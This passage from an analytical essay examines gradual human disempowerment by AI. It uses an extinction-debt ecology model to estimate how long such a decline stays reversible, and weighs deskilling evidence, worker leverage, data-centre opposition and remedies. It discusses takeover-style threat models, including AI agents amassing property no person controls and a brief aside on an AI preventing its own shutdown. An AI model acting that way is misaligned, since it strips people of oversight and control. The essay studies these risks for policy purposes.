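Since 2025, researchers have tried to define human influence more directly, but they have not agreed on a measure. Kulveit and colleagues proposed a list of measures in 2025. For the economy, it includes AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much these systems spend without supervision. For culture, it includes the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by people. For politics, it includes the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law.

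These quantities are hard to calculate. National accounts record who receives income, and an AI system normally receives none, so its output appears in the wages and profits of the people and firms that use it. If a programmer and an agent write software together, there is no obvious way to divide its value between them. A simple count of decisions can mislead because one merger may matter more than a million orders for stationery. Legislation was growing more complex long before AI, so that measure would have to be compared with its earlier trend. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of the systems they want to measure lack an outside reference point.

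Researchers also lack an exact definition of gradual disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that even within military AI, the concept needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. The paper suggests that once the concept is clearer, methods similar to forecasting from past trends, or studies that follow the same subjects over time, might detect disempowerment before its worst effects.

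Defining control is easiest for an organisation with somebody in charge. A company, for example, can check whether its board can still overrule a purchasing system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no such central authority, and that its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions. The paper therefore treats human control as a collective capacity to set goals and change them. It also argues that control can disappear through many small acts of delegation, each of which may be reasonable. Auditing companies one at a time could miss this, because every company might pass while total delegation kept growing.

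*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where they have strong influence. The scale is conceptual shorthand, and the paper acknowledges that the scale does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A score of 0.5 could describe a society in which everybody has moderate influence, or one in which half the population has a lot and the rest have none. The score would also depend on which kinds of influence are judged to matter.

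*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies patterns of disempowerment in people's real use of chatbots. It argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with independent AI agents. If those teams do better than people working alone, but their work reflects human values less well, people could lose influence while keeping their jobs. Employment figures would not show this loss, nor would hiring figures if firms still recruited people for the teams.

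Whether people can take decisions back may matter more than how many they hand over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and rules. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Researchers could look for early signs of this loss by recording how often organisations try to take work back from AI systems, how many succeed, and how long it takes. A hospital that has handed its scheduling to an AI system but can return it to staff within a week has kept more control than one that still makes half of its scheduling decisions but no longer employs anyone who could make the rest.

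## How long a decline can still be reversed

A hospital can take scheduling back from an AI system while it still employs people who know how to do the scheduling, but not for long after the last of them leaves. Habitat restoration has a similar time limit, and *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration* (Meyer, 2018) shows how to calculate the latest date at which it still saves a species.

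### Why the deadline comes before extinction

In the 1994 model of scattered plants, a species recovers from any number above zero once enough habitat comes back. Meyer changed one part of that model. The colonisation rate is no longer a constant, c, but depends on the share of sites that the species occupies, p:

C(p) = cp/(a + p)

When the species occupies a share a of the sites, its colonisation rate is half of c, and the rate approaches zero as the species becomes very rare. This can happen to plants that grow too far apart to pollinate each other, for example. Ecologists call it an Allee effect. With D as the share of sites destroyed and m as the mortality rate, the occupied share now changes at the rate

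dp/dt = C(p)p(1 − D − p) − mp

Gains equal losses when cp(1 − D − p) = m(a + p). If D is small enough, this equation has two solutions. A healthy population settles at the larger one, and the smaller one is the recovery threshold. Below this threshold, the species founds too few new populations to replace the ones it loses, and it dies out even if the habitat is good. The restoration deadline is therefore when the population falls to the threshold, which can be long before the last individual dies.

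In Meyer's example, c is 0.25, a is 0.1 and m is 0.1. With no habitat loss, the species settles at about 52% of sites. It goes extinct if habitat loss exceeds 20%. With the same c and m but no Allee effect, the threshold is 60%, so a species that has difficulty spreading at low numbers can withstand much less habitat loss.

Suppose 25% of the sites are then lost. Solving the equation shows that the species falls to 30% of sites in about 20 units of time, to 20% by time 59 and to 10% by time 122. If people now reduce the loss from 25% to 10%, the recovery threshold is 10%, so the deadline is 122. At that point the species still occupies a tenth of the original landscape, and without any restoration it would take another 50 units to fall to 1%. (The example assumes that the destruction hits only empty sites at first. If it hit occupied and empty sites equally, the deadline would be about 115.)

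The decline would be easy to miss for most of this period. After the quick fall to 30%, the species loses an average of 0.2 percentage points per unit for about 100 units. Surveys taken every ten units, with a margin of error of five points, would usually show no clear change from one to the next.

The deadline also depends on how much habitat people restore. The table gives the results for the same species after a 25% loss.

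| Habitat loss after restoration | Recovery threshold | Restoration deadline | Where the species settles if restored in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 16% of sites | 85 | 25% of sites |
| 10% | 10% of sites | 122 | 40% of sites |
| None | 8% of sites | 134 | 52% of sites |

At time 100, the smallest of these restorations would fail and the other two would succeed, so whether it is too late depends on which restoration is attempted.

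Recovery also takes longer when restoration starts near the deadline. If people reduce the loss to 10% at time 20, the species is back to 35% of sites 16 units later. Recovery to that level takes 61 units if they wait until time 92, and 104 if they wait until time 117. Somebody who restored the habitat at time 117 would see almost no improvement at first and might wrongly conclude that the restoration had failed.

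### Debts that are hard to detect

Meyer finds that an extinction debt is harder to detect when losses only slightly exceed gains, but people then also have more time to reverse the decline. In the example, habitat loss must be reduced to 10% within about 349 time units if 21% of the habitat is gone, but within only 41 if 40% is gone. At its slowest, the species with a 21% loss declines by 0.03 percentage points per time unit, which hardly any survey could detect. *From habitat decline to collapse* (2024), which uses a spatially explicit model, similarly finds that the decline can be arbitrarily slow close to the extinction threshold.

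If people lost security so gradually that ten years of good statistics could not show it, the reasoning behind Meyer's result would suggest that there was still plenty of time to respond. But the result assumes that habitat loss happens once and then stays fixed until people restore some of the habitat.

The deadline comes much sooner if the loss keeps growing. Suppose it starts at 21%, as before, but increases by 0.1 percentage points per unit of time. After 20 units the species occupies about 32% of sites, compared with 33% under the fixed loss, so a surveyor could not tell the two cases apart. But the deadline moves from about 349 units to about 102. By then 31% of the habitat is gone, and reducing the loss to 10% means restoring nearly twice as much habitat as under the fixed loss.

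When the pressure is growing, the past rate of decline is therefore a poor guide to the time left. Someone at time 20 who measured only the population might expect more than 300 time units but actually have about 80. Measuring how fast the pressure is growing would correct the mistake.

### How fast the pressure from AI is growing

AI's abilities are growing quickly by the most widely used measure, the time horizon estimated by METR, a research group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's earlier finding that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6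 months on METR's largely software tasks.

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold. If an official statistician waited for two years of hiring data before calling a change a trend, the horizon would grow about 11-fold at the old seven-month rate and about 100-fold at the new one.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

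The rate may also be increasing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one leading developer from the inside, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

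Progress on real work looks slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, extrapolating to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, so Naam's comparison is probably a better guide to how soon AI could take over whole jobs, while METR's trend shows what the models can do on well-specified tasks.

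The equivalent of habitat loss would be the share of work, electricity or land that people can no longer get, and neither measure tracks that share. On the Lawrence Berkeley forecast, US data centres' electricity use doubles about every three and a half years, so the pressure on electricity is growing far more slowly than AI's abilities, because people have to build the data centres and power stations. Pressure on office work could grow faster, since a firm can give a better model to thousands of employees in a day, but the firm still has to reorganise their work before it needs fewer of them.

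How long people have to reverse a decline is unknown, as is how fast that time is shortening. The model still gives a reason to measure both before employment clearly falls, because the population in the example reaches its deadline while it is still declining slowly.

### Whether people have a recovery threshold

A decline has a recovery threshold only if scarcity makes replacement harder. If employers stopped hiring young lawyers and then changed their minds, they could start recruiting again immediately, as long as there were still law schools and experienced lawyers to train the recruits. If those had gone too, renewed demand would not be enough. Loss of skills, bargaining power or ownership could each produce such a threshold, as could dependence on AI systems.

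Skills are the best-studied of the four. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had a chatbot that already had the answers. The experimenters then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped nearly twice as many.

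That experiment was flawed because it excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not weak participants who had got their answers from the chatbot. A second experiment based exclusions on a test that everyone took before the chatbot was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%.

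How people used the chatbot seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for help more when it was made cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

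These results come from sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. The control group had practised on all the problems unaided, so part of the gap may be due to practice the chatbot users missed rather than skill they lost. The three problems at the end are also too few to show whether the chatbot users would soon have caught up.

Longer studies are rarer. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster. *Brainrot* also says that a Polish colonoscopy study randomly assigned patients to AI, but the study only observed what happened before and after clinics introduced AI.

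The Polish study is the main evidence about experienced professionals. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, finding more adenomas lowers patients' later risk of bowel cancer and death. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI. They found adenomas in 28.4% of those from the three months before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% of those from the three months after.

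The six-point drop is worrying, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. Margondai and colleagues list three reasons for doubt. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial also found that this type of AI did not improve detection, so it is less clear why doctors would come to depend on it.

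Earlier technologies give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. In another review, of more than 400,000 older adults, people who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be because healthier people use more of it. Generative AI could be different because it can do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but this is still a hypothesis.

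Even a real loss of skill need not be permanent, much as a plant that has vanished from a site can regrow from seed left in the soil. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says that bringing back the practice AI displaced is a straightforward remedy in principle. It also describes this kind of loss as easy to detect, because people do worse on tests they used to pass.

The threshold is more likely to be found in a profession than in a person, because people who never learned the skill have nothing to revive. Suppose a hospital needs to perform at least 300 of one type of operation a year to train a surgeon properly, and AI-guided machines take over all but 200. The existing surgeons can carry on, but the hospital can no longer train new ones. If the machines later proved unsafe, the hospital could return the operations to people and restart the training while those surgeons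 were still working, but after the last one retired it would also have to find a teacher.

Teachers can come from other countries, and books and recordings preserve a lot. AI might also teach people the skills it has displaced. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that a chatbot's design can reduce how often people simply take its answers. It also notes that guarded tutoring systems have prevented losses but have not yet been shown to raise unaided performance above what people achieve without any AI. A profession would pass its recovery threshold only if all these sources of teaching were inadequate. That seems unlikely for most office work and more plausible for skills that people learn by doing them next to an expert.

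### Bargaining power, ownership and dependence

Workers' bargaining power could have a sharper threshold than their skills. Suppose a port needs 100 crane operators, and a strike by most of them stops it. After automation the port needs only ten, and managers can do the operators' work for a month during a strike. The operators have lost 90% of the jobs but nearly all of their power to stop the port. They can't win that power back by striking, so somebody else, such as a legislature, would have to restore it.

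This threshold depends on how long the port could run without its workers, not just on how many there are. An employer can increase that time without anyone losing a job. Conversely, if nobody could stand in for the ten remaining operators, each of them would have more power than before. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states that no longer need their citizens' taxes, and both are arguments about mechanism, not measurements.

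A family that lives on its investments can calculate the minimum it must own to avoid running out. Suppose it has $500,000 that earns 5% a year after inflation, and it spends $30,000 a year. To sustain that spending forever, it would need $30,000/0.05, or $600,000. With only $500,000, its investments shrink, slowly at first and then faster, and run out in about 36 years.

Now suppose the family can get an extra income of $10,000 a year. It then needs only $20,000 a year from its investments, which lowers the threshold to $400,000. Its investments stay above $400,000 for about 14 years. If the extra income starts in year 10, the money never runs out. If it starts in year 20, when $328,000 is left, the money still runs out, but in about year 54 instead of year 36. The restoration deadline is year 14, although the family can pay all its bills for 22 years after that even without the extra income.

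People with good wages can save enough to get back above such a threshold, so losing both work and property is more dangerous than losing either alone. But a government could still reverse a loss that a family cannot, as with the pensioner whose costs outgrew her income.

Dependence on an AI system becomes hard to reverse when rebuilding the alternative takes longer than people can do without the system. Suppose a distributor uses an AI system to plan deliveries to a city's food shops, which hold a week's stock. If the distributor still employs 30 human planners, it could switch the system off and keep most shelves filled. If it employs none and training them takes six months, switching the system off would leave the city short of food for most of that time.

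The distributor could still train planners first and then switch the system off one district at a time. "Cannot be switched off" therefore often means that nobody can do it quickly, and the time needed is something a company can measure and shorten in advance. (An AI system that actively prevented people from switching it off would be a case of takeover, not of slow loss.)

Aviation shows why keeping people employed is not enough. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that cockpit automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next, which are the skills a crew needs when the automation fails. Human planners who only watch an AI system could lose the same abilities, so a realistic test would require them to plan some deliveries without it.

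### Support that only postpones a loss

Meyer points out that adding animals to a shrinking habitat delays extinction but does not prevent it. In the example with a 25% habitat loss, no population is large enough to sustain itself. If people bring the species back from 20% to 30% of sites at time 59, it falls to 20% again about 39 units later. They could keep the species going by repeating this every 39 units, but they would have to continue indefinitely.

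Payments to people who have lost their income can work in the same way. If rent and food cost a household $2,000 a month and its wages have fallen to $1,500, a $500 payment closes the gap. If wages keep falling or rents keep rising, the gap reopens, and somebody has to keep raising the payment. The household's consumption looks stable, but it depends more and more on a decision that other people make each year.

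The same $10,000 a year made the family with investments permanently secure if it started in year 10 but only delayed its ruin if it started in year 20, so the outcome isn't determined by whether support comes in cash. It depends more on whether the support grows with the cost of what people need, and whether people could keep it against the wishes of those who pay for it. An equal share of all land rent grows as rents grow, and if citizens held it as property that courts protected, it would be harder to remove than a yearly grant that a finance minister can cut in a bad year.

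Restoring the basis of people's security would mean giving them back what they used to rely on or a durable replacement. Depending on what they had lost, this could be land, shares in AI companies, training places with experienced teachers, or a legal right to have a person make certain decisions. These measures can fail too. Shares are little use to a family that has to sell them to pay next month's rent, so such a family may need cash first.

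Postponing a loss is therefore still useful when it leaves time for another remedy. In the model, bringing the species back from 20% to 30% of sites at time 59 moves the deadline for restoring the habitat from time 122 to about 161, a gain of about 39 units. The extra time is less useful if the habitat keeps shrinking, and useless if people take the larger population as proof that the problem has gone away.

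After the deadline, reducing the habitat loss and adding animals can together save the species even when neither would alone. At time 130, the species occupies about 8.5% of sites. Cutting the habitat loss to 10% is no longer enough to save it, and neither is adding animals to the damaged habitat. But the species recovers if people make that cut and also raise the population above 10% of sites. Similarly, a profession that had lost its teachers might need both renewed demand for its work and experienced people from abroad.

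### What a late recovery costs

Saving a species does not return it to its original level. In Meyer's example, timely restoration to a 10% loss leaves it on 40% of sites, almost a quarter below the original 52%. The species also falls short while it recovers, which ecologists call a recovery debt. A species restored at time 20 is back on 35% of sites by time 36, while one restored at time 117 reaches that level at about time 220.

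Field evidence also suggests that recovery is slow. Vahter, Zárate Martínez and colleagues, in *Time-lagged responses of soil biota are pervasive and require new approaches*, describe "recovery credit", the species that a restored habitat has yet to regain but eventually will. Fungal communities in some tropical forests still differ more than 80 years after farming and logging stopped. A community can also settle into a new stable state and never return. But most of the 140 field studies that Vahter and colleagues reviewed covered a decade or less. Evidence for longer delays usually comes from comparing places with different histories, which may also differ in other ways.

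Gawecka and Bascompte (2024), in *Habitat restoration and the recovery of metacommunities*, found with computer models that communities have more trouble recovering if the landscape was highly fragmented before restoration. In such landscapes, the choice of sites matters as well as the amount of habitat restored. In the models, restoring sites next to the places with the most species works better in the short term. For species that depend on each other, such as plants and their pollinators, it is better in the long term to add sites that reconnect the landscape.

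A human occupation can take decades to recover even if it has no recovery threshold. The occupation in the earlier example has 100,000 workers, with 2,500 at each age from 22 to 61. If employers cut hiring by 30% for ten years and then return to normal, 7,500 workers are missing. The total stays at 92,500 for the next 30 years, because the missing workers would not have retired before then, and returns to 100,000 only 50 years after the cuts began. Meanwhile, the gap moves up through the age groups. About 25 years after hiring recovers, the occupation is short of workers in their late forties and fifties, who would have been training younger ones.

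Employers could shorten this if they were willing to hire older beginners. A person who is shut out of an occupation at 22 and enters it at 35 has still lost 13 years of experience and pay in that occupation. Restoring the number of jobs would improve the occupation's statistics before it repaired these careers, and some of the people affected would retire before it helped them.

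## Whether societies would act in time

People who are losing work or income can vote, strike, go to court or break machines, unlike the oaks of Killarney, which could do nothing about the shrub that shaded out their seedlings. Anyone who predicts a slow human decline has to explain why none of these responses would stop it.

### Feedback that checks the harm

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios mostly skip this explanation. He examines two of them closely, Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks. Both involve feedback, in which the effects of a change influence the change itself. Jedlička says they include feedback that makes matters worse, as when AI firms spend their profits on lobbying for more automation, but leave out feedback that checks the harm, as when layoffs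 lead to protests and then regulation.

Jedlička starts from the point that people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. A forecast about AI can instead prevent what it predicts. If voters believe AI will take their jobs within ten years, they may elect a government that stops this from happening. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development, possibly long before AI has the abilities people fear.

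These beliefs matter most when people organise. Jedlička's examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks workers threatened by AI may be better placed to organise, because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to form a rival camp, which could lead to open conflict.

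Countries also differ in how they would respond. The European Union's tradition of job protection and social security may soften the shock, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how firms use AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way.

These are good reasons to expect resistance, but weaker reasons to expect it to succeed. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the Luddites did not stop the machines. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that a gradual decline could last a long time before any revolt began. Reactions to a forecast can also help it come true, as when students avoid a subject because they expect AI to take the jobs in that field.

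### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI with one that builds up from smaller harms. In the gradual case, different AI systems each do local damage, which spreads through connected parts of society and combines with damage from elsewhere. Each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next, until an event it would once have withstood causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

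Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

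Kasirzadeh's weakened society would collapse only if something triggered it, whereas a species with an extinction debt dies out even if nothing else goes wrong. The society is more like a population so small that one drought could wipe it out. The remedy also differs, because sturdier power grids could prevent the collapse without restoring anybody's income.

Jedlička's charge that Kasirzadeh counts only feedback that worsens harm is too strong. She describes citizens resisting surveillance, allows for recoveries, and asks how researchers could detect when corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. But in her account, governments respond to the resistance with more surveillance, and the recoveries don't last. She and Jedlička therefore disagree mainly about how strong the corrective feedback would be.

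### Why resistance might weaken as the need for it grows

Kulveit and colleagues' paper, published in January 2025, well before Jedlička's critique, already contains a reply to it. People influence the economy, the state and culture partly because all three depend on them. If AI reduces that dependence, people could lose influence in all three together, and then they couldn't use one to regain influence in the others.

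Harm can also spread through the links between the three. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to influence legislators and public attitudes. AI firms could do the same, and would have more money for it as they replaced more workers.

Attempts to protect people from these losses can create a new dependence on the state. If a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people can afford what they need again, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, a state that regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens gains power over what they read and hear.

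Revolt is the last resort, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken it too. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government break up protests before they grew.

A toy calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let s be the share of today's need for human work that remains, and suppose that people's grievance is 1 − s. Let v be the part of their leverage that doesn't depend on being needed, such as a vote that officials respect whatever the voter earns. The pressure for change is grievance times leverage:

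(1 − s)(v + (1 − v)s)

| Need for human work that remains (s) | Pressure if all leverage depends on being needed (v = 0) | Pressure if half of it does (v = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 |

If all of people's leverage depends on being needed, pressure peaks when half of the need has gone. When 90% has gone, pressure is as weak as it was at 10%. If at least half of their leverage is independent of work, pressure never falls. These numbers are only illustrative, and well-paid people without work might have no grievance. But Jedlička's argument works best if the independent share, v, is large, while Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think it is small and would shrink as AI took over policing and administration.

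### Whether rights depend on being needed

Strikes depend almost entirely on employers needing the workers. Hollywood's writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a 148-day strike in 2023, when studios could not make most of their programmes without them. Refusing to pay tax similarly puts pressure only on a government that needs the money.

Votes are different, since no democracy requires voters to have a job. Retired people are the best evidence that voters can do well without being economically needed. In most years since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. But the workers who pay for pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The owners of AI firms would have less personal reason to support people whose work nobody needed.

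Rights can also outlast the need that helped to create them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes, labour and military service. Britain fits this fairly well. It extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war fought with mass conscription. But nobody lost the vote when conscription ended in 1960. This supports Jedlička's side, though Britain still needed its citizens' work and taxes.

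Property rights don't require the owner to be useful, since children and retired people can own houses, but courts and police have to enforce them. The decline of Europe's aristocracies shows how much owners depend on this enforcement. British landowners lost income when cheap imported grain reduced farm rents from the 1870s, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws. Many families sold land, often to pay inheritance taxes, but a few that own parts of central London are still extremely rich. In Russia, the new government took the nobles' estates without compensation in 1917.

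Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, uses the English aristocracy's loss of power to entrepreneurs as an example of how owning capital can fail to preserve power when technology changes quickly. That is a fair reading, but the nobles lost power slowly, and mostly relative to others. The industrialists who overtook them also wanted secure property, so they had no wish to weaken the laws that protected it. People might be protected in the same way if AI firms relied on the same courts as they do. That protection would be much weaker if the firms could protect their assets without human courts, just as the Russian revolutionaries did not need the old courts.

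States funded by oil revenue are the closest existing case of governments that don't need their citizens' taxes. Saudi Arabia has no personal income tax for its citizens and no elected national legislature. Yet when revolts spread across the Arab world in 2011, its king announced about $130 billion in extra spending, so the government evidently still feared its people. In 2020, after oil prices fell, the government tripled its sales tax to 15%, and citizens had no vote on it.

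Norway was a democracy long before it found large oil fields in 1969. It still taxes its citizens heavily, saves much of the oil revenue in a public fund, and lets parliament decide how much of the fund to spend. The contrast suggests that having strong institutions before the money arrives matters, though two countries are too few to settle the question. Both also still employ people as soldiers, police and officials, so they are weak evidence about a state that could fill those roles without people.

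### Resistance to data centres

Americans are already opposing data centres, while most estimates of the effect on household electricity bills are still small. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly matching the total for all of 2025. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) counts 833 opposition groups in 49 states. For the second quarter, Data Center Watch found 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). These totals combine blocked and delayed projects, so they overstate how much construction people have prevented.

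Voters then decided 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November 2026. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that all but one went against data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres. A Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

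States have moved more slowly than towns. In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide halt on new large data centres. The halt applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine's legislature had passed a similar measure, but the governor vetoed it because it would have stopped a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026).

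| Measure | What it changed | What limits its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local votes, November 2026 | Banned or restricted data centres in dozens of communities | Some votes were only advisory, and developers can build elsewhere |
| New York's halt | Stopped state permits for new large data centres | It lasts up to a year, and the biggest data centres had mostly gone to other states |
| Maine's bill | Nothing, because of the veto | One town's need for investment outweighed a statewide limit |
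| South Dakota's laws SB 135 and HB 1038 | Set new requirements for large data centres to cover infrastructure | They affect who pays, not how much AI firms build |

New York also plans to make developers contribute to grid upgrades. Such rules could protect households even if they don't stop any projects. In the earlier example, a utility spent $400 million a year on equipment for a data centre. If the data centre had to cover that cost even after closing, other customers would pay 13.8 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 17.2 while it was running, and 15 cents instead of 19 after it closed.

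Polls show broad support for limits on data centres. Trapnell cites an October survey in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a national figure, and also reports that developers have started to fight back and have won some disputes. These polls don't measure support for slowing AI. Someone who wants faster AI may still object to a data centre next door, and an office worker who fears for her job may not live near one.

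Jedlička is right, then, that people can organise before a loss is large. But data centres are unusually easy to oppose because they are visible and need local permission, whereas an employer can leave a vacancy unfilled without a public hearing. The Maine veto shows how a struggling town's need for investment can weaken resistance, and a county that already gets much of its tax revenue from data centres has even more to lose. These cases don't test the claim that people's influence shrinks as AI replaces them, because American voters are still needed as workers and taxpayers.

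### What each remedy would protect

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They describe several possible measures but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit cuts into firms' profits, the more reason they have to get around it, and countries that accept limits may lose power to those that don't.

Reserving energy and land would protect access to necessities directly. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, defends the state's halt partly on these grounds, saying data centres threaten to raise bills and deplete natural resources. A lasting policy could give every household the right to buy, say, 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year at a fixed price, and zone enough land for farming to feed the population.

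The pressure to weaken such a reserve would grow with its value. If an acre earns $200 a year from crops and a developer offers $5,000, the owner would gain $4,800 a year from rezoning. Letting households sell their unused electricity would give them a reason to defend the reserve, but the law would have to stop them from selling their right to it in a bad year. Legislators could create a reserve late if they could still enforce it, but it would be easier before they had to take land or electricity away from firms already using it.

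Broad ownership of AI capital would protect people's income when wages fall. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed taxing large American companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares that would go to all adult citizens. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax and citizens never sold theirs, the public would own 22% of these companies after ten years and half after 28. Because the transfer is slow, it has to start long before people need the income.

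Shareholders would also need enough control over AI-run firms to insist on dividends. A public fund could hold the shares so that poor families didn't have to sell them. Citizens of countries without large AI companies would get nothing from Altman's plan, and their governments could tax only the business that foreign AI companies did within their borders.

Taxes and transfers are quicker. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue to support people and subsidise human participation in important sectors. A legislature could begin payments within months of a collapse in wages, so they don't have to be in place beforehand. But the payments increase people's dependence on the state, and a later government can cut them.

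Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Alaskans still receive a payment, probably because they can vote out politicians who abolish it, but its size depends on each year's budget. A constitutional right to a share of AI revenue would be more secure, but people would need to win it while they still had enough influence to change a constitution.

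Kulveit and colleagues also propose restricting AI ownership of property, which would stop AI agents from accumulating wealth that no person controls. A law could require every bank account, company and plot of land to have a named human owner who can give orders about it.

A law against AI agents owning property would be easy to evade if owners signed whatever their AI systems suggested. It also would not help people who own no property, or restrain AI agents in countries without such a law. Timing matters more for this law than for most remedies, because preventing AI agents from acquiring property requires only a rule about future purchases. Once they owned a large share of the economy, a government would have to confiscate it from owners who had the means to resist.

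Keeping human capacity in essential services would protect people's ability to take back decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions. For the food distributor in the earlier example, this could mean keeping its 30 planners employed and their skills in use. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost $3 per person annually in a city of a million. A distributor without planners could still undercut one that kept them, so the rule would have to bind every distributor. It would also have to take effect before the last experienced planners left, because the restoration deadline applies to skills.

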